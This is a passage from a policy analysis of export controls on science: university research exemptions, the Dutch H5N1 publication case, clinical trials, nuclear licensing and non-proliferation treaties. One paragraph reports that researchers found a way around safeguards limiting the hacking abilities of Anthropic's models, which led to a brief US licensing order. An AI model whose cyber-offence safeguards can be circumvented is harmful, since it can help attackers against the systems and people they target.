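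Most university work avoids the rule through an exemption for "fundamental research". *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the idea to a directive President Reagan issued in 1985. Under the directive, the results of research that scientists ordinarily publish should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify federally funded work if it needs to control it. The export regulations now exempt know-how from research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Restricting such work would achieve little, since a rival could soon read the paper.

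BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains how this applies to biology.

| Activity at an American university | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A foreign student joins a salmonella project whose results the team will publish | No |
| A foreign student learns to run a controlled fermenter | No, because know-how for "use" must also cover installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it |
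| A company shares secret know-how about a controlled item on condition that nobody publishes it | Possibly, if a foreign national will see it |
| The university sends a controlled pathogen to a foreign partner | Possibly, because the exemption covers only know-how and software |

The exemption is less useful when companies are involved, as Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) pointed out when the Commerce Department was first considering controls on genetic engineering. Biotechnology companies pay for a good deal of university research and often want to keep the results secret. A new biotechnology entry could therefore restrict many joint projects even if the exemption did not change.

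Some members of Congress think the exemption is too generous. BIS confirms that it lets American scientists do fundamental research even with institutions on the Entity List, provided the scientists do not send those institutions controlled equipment. In February 2026 two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who had published about 58 papers with Energy Department support. By the chairmen's count, 31 of these were joint papers with a centre that belongs to China's nuclear weapons laboratory. Weapons designers could have read the papers without collaborating on them, but working alongside an expert teaches people things that a paper leaves out.

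A bill from September 2025 would deny federal funding for fundamental research done with any Chinese university that does work for the country's defence. This is milder than a licensing rule, since a scientist who breaks a funding condition loses a grant but does not usually commit a crime. However, the definition could cover many of China's leading universities, including their cancer and climate researchers, so a list of particular laboratories would do less damage.

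A restriction based on nationality can disrupt access for everyone. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own employees in the United States. The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that two weeks later the department exempted the company's foreign staff and some trusted partners for one of the models, and that it withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days.

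The department relied partly on its Section 1758 power to impose interim controls, and it could use the same power for biotechnology. A drug company would be able to work out who had access more easily than Anthropic did, but it might have to send home half a research team. The quick withdrawal is somewhat reassuring. Officials could avoid most of the disruption by exempting existing employees from the start.

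### The Dutch influenza paper

The Netherlands once required an export licence for a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led a study of whether H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. He wanted to publish it in the American journal *Science*. A board that advises the US government on biosecurity first recommended leaving out some details. In March 2012 the board accepted a revised version, although a third of its members still objected.

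The Dutch government then required an export permit for the manuscript. H5N1 was on the EU's dual-use list, so officials argued that sending the manuscript to a journal outside the EU would export controlled technology. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time any European government had required an export permit for a manuscript. The maximum penalty for ignoring the requirement was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

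Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export permit for his H5N1 paper. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He later applied under protest. The government granted the permit on April 27, 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

The medical centre challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the paper was covered by EU exemptions for "basic scientific research" and for information already in the public domain. On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments, finding that the team had pursued a practical goal and had gone beyond published methods. The court also held that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their research is basic, because the state could then not meet its duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Since 2004, that resolution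 has required every country to control exports that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would also need permits.

In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. It held that the lower court should not have decided the case, because the centre had received its permit and so had suffered no loss. The appeal court did not say whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to require a permit.

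Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on biosecurity at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that most people involved assumed that scientists still needed a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying for one. His slides for a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention that August, *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), still described a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis.

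The American and European exemptions would probably have applied differently to this paper. The American one covers both basic and applied research and depends mainly on whether the scientists intend to publish. The European one depends on the purpose of the research. In this case, the government was worried about publication itself. The American test is easier for a laboratory to apply, but under it officials cannot stop publication of a dangerous method unless they have classified the work or attached conditions to its funding.

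The Dutch government had a serious reason to intervene. Fouchier argued that others had already published the methods, but Enemark replies that collecting scattered information in one paper can make it much easier to use. Export law was still a poor tool. Officials used it after the team had finished the work and Fouchier had announced the result at a conference. By van der Bruggen's reading, a paper in a Dutch journal would formally have needed no licence, even though people worldwide could have read it within minutes.

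Officials also had to choose between allowing the whole paper and blocking it. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the full findings to named scientists and health officials who need them. This might work for a small group, but the findings would be hard to keep secure if they went to enough people to be useful in a pandemic. The Royal Academy suggested a standing advisory board that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards. The idea was sound, because a team can change an experiment much more easily before doing it, but the government did not set up the board.

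### Disease surveillance, vaccines and clinical trials

Health officials track an outbreak by collecting samples, sequencing the pathogen's genes and comparing results with colleagues abroad. Export controls can slow the first step because control lists name particular pathogens, and it may be unclear whether they cover a new one. In early 2020 virologists placed the COVID-19 virus in the same species as the SARS virus, which was already on the Australia Group's list. Millett and Rutten (2020), in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, argue that lists based on such classifications created needless ambiguity about whether the new virus was controlled. They suggest that officials could instead define entries by genetic sequence, disease or what a pathogen can do.

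A short delay matters more in an epidemic than in ordinary trade. If cases double every five days, 100 cases grow to 6,400 during a 30-day licence review. Laboratories can share a genetic sequence in seconds, which is enough to start designing some vaccines and tests, but they may need the live virus to find out whether an existing vaccine still works.

The US data rule excludes pathogen data from its definition of human genomic data, as Hogan Lovells points out, so an American laboratory can still send a flu virus's genome to China.

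Joint clinical trials are more exposed, even though the Justice Department exempted many of them. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption covers clinical investigations that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and the department created it in response to concerns about drug development. In mid-2025, however, the FDA blamed the exemption for letting companies send Americans' DNA abroad without trial participants' knowledge. The FDA said it would review trials that had relied on the exemption and stop new ones that could not meet its standards for consent and domestic handling of samples, according to Epstein Becker Green. That September, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, tightened its own rules on sharing human samples. The University of Rochester now has to explain both sets of rules to its researchers.

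A company may therefore hesitate to use an exemption that is still in force. The FDA was right that people should know where their samples are going, but a clear consent form would tell them. Requiring all laboratory work to be done in the United States could make a joint trial impractical, which matters most for cancers that are common in China and rare in the United States.

Controls on instruments can also affect clinical trials. Researchers use flow cytometers to measure how immune cells respond to a vaccine. If a hospital in Shanghai has to use a different machine from its partner in Chicago, their results are harder to compare. Some of the fermenters and filters that vaccine factories need are on control lists, and a factory waiting for a replacement part may have to stop production.

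Supporters of the controls can reply that most of these shipments are still legal and that licensing exists to distinguish a vaccine factory from a weapons programme. This is a good reason to keep the licences, but officials don't need to examine every shipment from the beginning. They could approve known public health laboratories and vaccine makers in advance, let exporters service machines they have already sold, and set a deadline of a few days for licensing samples during a declared emergency. An importer that diverted anything would lose its approval. None of these exemptions would solve the separate problem of access to drugs invented in China, which comes from the proposed investment ban.

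### Low-carbon power

A nine-month wait for a Part 810 authorisation, the average in 2019 and 2020, could add up to about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions for a 300-megawatt reactor. This assumes that the wait postpones the whole project and that the buyer burns coal in the meantime. A reactor of that size running 90 per cent of the time produces about 1.8 million megawatt-hours in nine months, and a coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

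The true figure is usually much lower, because a utility can choose a site, arrange loans and train staff while it waits for a licence, and construction delays tend to be far longer than licensing delays. The buyer can also order from another supplier. If it quickly switches to a Russian reactor, there is little harm to the climate, but the United States loses its say over whether the buyer enriches uranium. If the buyer cannot switch, the climate harm is greater, but the American conditions still apply. Critics of slow licensing sometimes count both harms in full for the same sale.

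A buyer that switches to a Russian or Chinese supplier may still face strict conditions, since both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But members do not always apply the group's rules in the same way. China has built reactors in Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and allows inspections at only some of its nuclear sites. China said that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered the later reactors, but the United States disputed this.

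Officials could speed up reviews without weakening any condition. They could begin them when a utility invites bids, and a deadline would force agencies that disagree to take their dispute to someone who can settle it.

Extending controls to other energy technologies could harm the climate more than nuclear controls. The European Commission's 2023 list of critical technologies includes solar panels and batteries, and China's draft list of October 2026 would restrict 12 solar technologies. Countries are building solar power much faster than nuclear power, so anything that makes panels more expensive affects emissions sooner. Solar panels also pose almost no weapons risk, so the only reasons to control them are economic rivalry and dependence.

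### What the treaties promise

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. The countries with weapons also promise, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament.

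Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to the promise not to seek weapons. Supplier countries conclude that they may refuse a buyer they distrust and that no country is entitled to a particular reactor from a particular seller. Many developing countries reply that the right means little if the few countries that sell the technology can refuse without giving a reason.

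The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar bargain. Article III forbids members to transfer biological agents, or to help anyone obtain them, for use in weapons. Article X requires them to "facilitate" exchange for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease. Enemark sees a clear tension between the two articles, because both can apply to the same fermenter or research paper.

This tension is harder to manage than the one in the nuclear treaty because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that sells a reactor can rely on the IAEA to check what happens to the fuel, but one that sells a fermenter has to rely on its own judgment of the buyer before the sale.

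Neither treaty mentions slowing a rival's economy. A government that refuses to sell a pathogen to a suspected weapons programme is carrying out Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, but if it refuses to sell a cytometer to a Chinese cancer laboratory, it has to show some connection with weapons. In its January 2025 rule, the Commerce Department said only that data from cytometers could "possibly" contribute to biological weapons.

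### China's argument and the suppliers' reply

China took this complaint to the United Nations in 2021, when it proposed a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. *Arms-curbs proposal by China passed in UN* (Zhang, 2021), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes it as China's first arms-control proposal there in 30 years. In the General Assembly vote on the resolution, 78 countries were in favour, 53 were against and 32 abstained (*Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021). The supporters were 60 per cent of the countries voting yes or no, but only 40 per cent of the UN's 193 members.

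The UN General Assembly passed further versions in 2022 and 2024. In the 2024 resolution, which has the same title, the Assembly notes with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It objects to attempts to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements", an apparent reference to groups such as the Australia Group. It urges governments not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations and suggests they might write guiding principles. Like other resolutions of this kind, the 2024 resolution is not binding. It put the subject on the agenda for the session that opened in September 2026.

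The argument for the resolutions is that weapons controls depend on help from countries that sell very little of the technology themselves. Their customs officers have to open the right containers, and their governments have to let inspectors into undeclared sites. These countries have less reason to take on that burden if they think the United States uses the same rules to protect its own companies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that non-proliferation "should not undermine the rights of all countries" to use technology peacefully.

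American policy has given this argument some support. The 2018 policy on nuclear equipment set a presumption of refusal for exports that would help China compete directly with American companies. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has justified chip controls partly by citing weapons of mass destruction, but it has applied those controls to almost every kind of Chinese company.

Supplier countries reply that controls make peaceful trade possible. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, which gave suppliers good reason to doubt any buyer's promise of peaceful use. Inspections and licences gave exporters enough confidence to keep selling, and American nuclear agreements now cover 50 countries. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously with China's vote, also requires every country to have export controls.

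China's own conduct also weakens its complaint. It restricts rare-earth exports, has proposed bans on exporting gene-therapy platforms, and helps set the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But this does not weaken the complaint of a country such as Indonesia or Brazil, which had no part in writing the American chip rules and now needs licences because of them.

The suppliers' reply is convincing for controls on pathogens, enrichment plants and other items close to a weapon, but not for controls meant to keep a rival behind, because under those no inspection or promise by the buyer would get a sale approved. A Chinese hospital would be refused because it is Chinese, even if it proved that it treats patients.

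### Signs that consent is weakening

If the critics are right, countries should become less willing to cooperate on limiting weapons as economic controls spread. Most of the events that seem to fit this prediction have other causes.

| Possible sign | What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | The General Assembly passed the peaceful-uses resolution in 2021, 2022 and 2024 | Opposition to export controls |
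| Blocked decisions | Russia has blocked many Wassenaar additions since 2022 | The war in Ukraine |
| Failed conferences | Non-Proliferation Treaty members could not agree on a final document in 2015 or 2022 | Disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine |
| Refused inspections | Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 | Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites |
| Withheld samples | Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the World Health Organization in 2007 | Anger that it could not afford the resulting vaccines |
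| Rival controls | China expanded its own export restrictions | Economic rivalry with the United States |

Only the votes and China's export restrictions have much to do with economic controls. The votes are weak evidence, because a government can support a resolution and still stop suspicious shipments. Under the 2024 text, countries should not abuse the right to peaceful uses to spread weapons. China's restrictions mostly add to the international control groups and have not replaced them. China remains in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its biological list resembles the Australia Group's.

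Some evidence points against a general loss of faith in non-proliferation. The number of countries with an Additional Protocol in force has risen slightly since 2021, to more than 140. Governments accept the protocol's wider inspections voluntarily, so a loss of faith should affect that number early.

The Indonesian case is the most worrying precedent, even though export controls did not cause it. Indonesia felt cheated of the benefits of research and withheld flu samples that everyone else needed. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples and get better access to vaccines in return. Enemark notes that American officials cited this agreement in 2012 as a reason not to censor the Dutch paper, since developing countries might stop sending samples if rich ones kept the results to themselves. Broad controls on biotechnology could cause the same resentment.

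There would be more direct evidence of erosion if a government refused to stop a suspicious shipment or renew its inspections, and gave chip or biotechnology controls as the reason. Another sign would be Nuclear Suppliers Group members selling items that a fellow member had refused to export on weapons grounds. No prominent case of either has come to light. But the broad chip controls are only four years old, and it would be difficult to detect a customs service that had quietly stopped trying to catch suspicious shipments.

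Governments can reduce the risk to weapons treaties by keeping national-security technology controls legally separate from treaty controls and describing each honestly. The COINS Act partly does this, because its investment bans are American law and do not use the lists or inspections that the treaties depend on. The Treasury made the separation less clear when it cited biological weapons among its reasons for a ban that also covers cancer drugs and maize ethanol.
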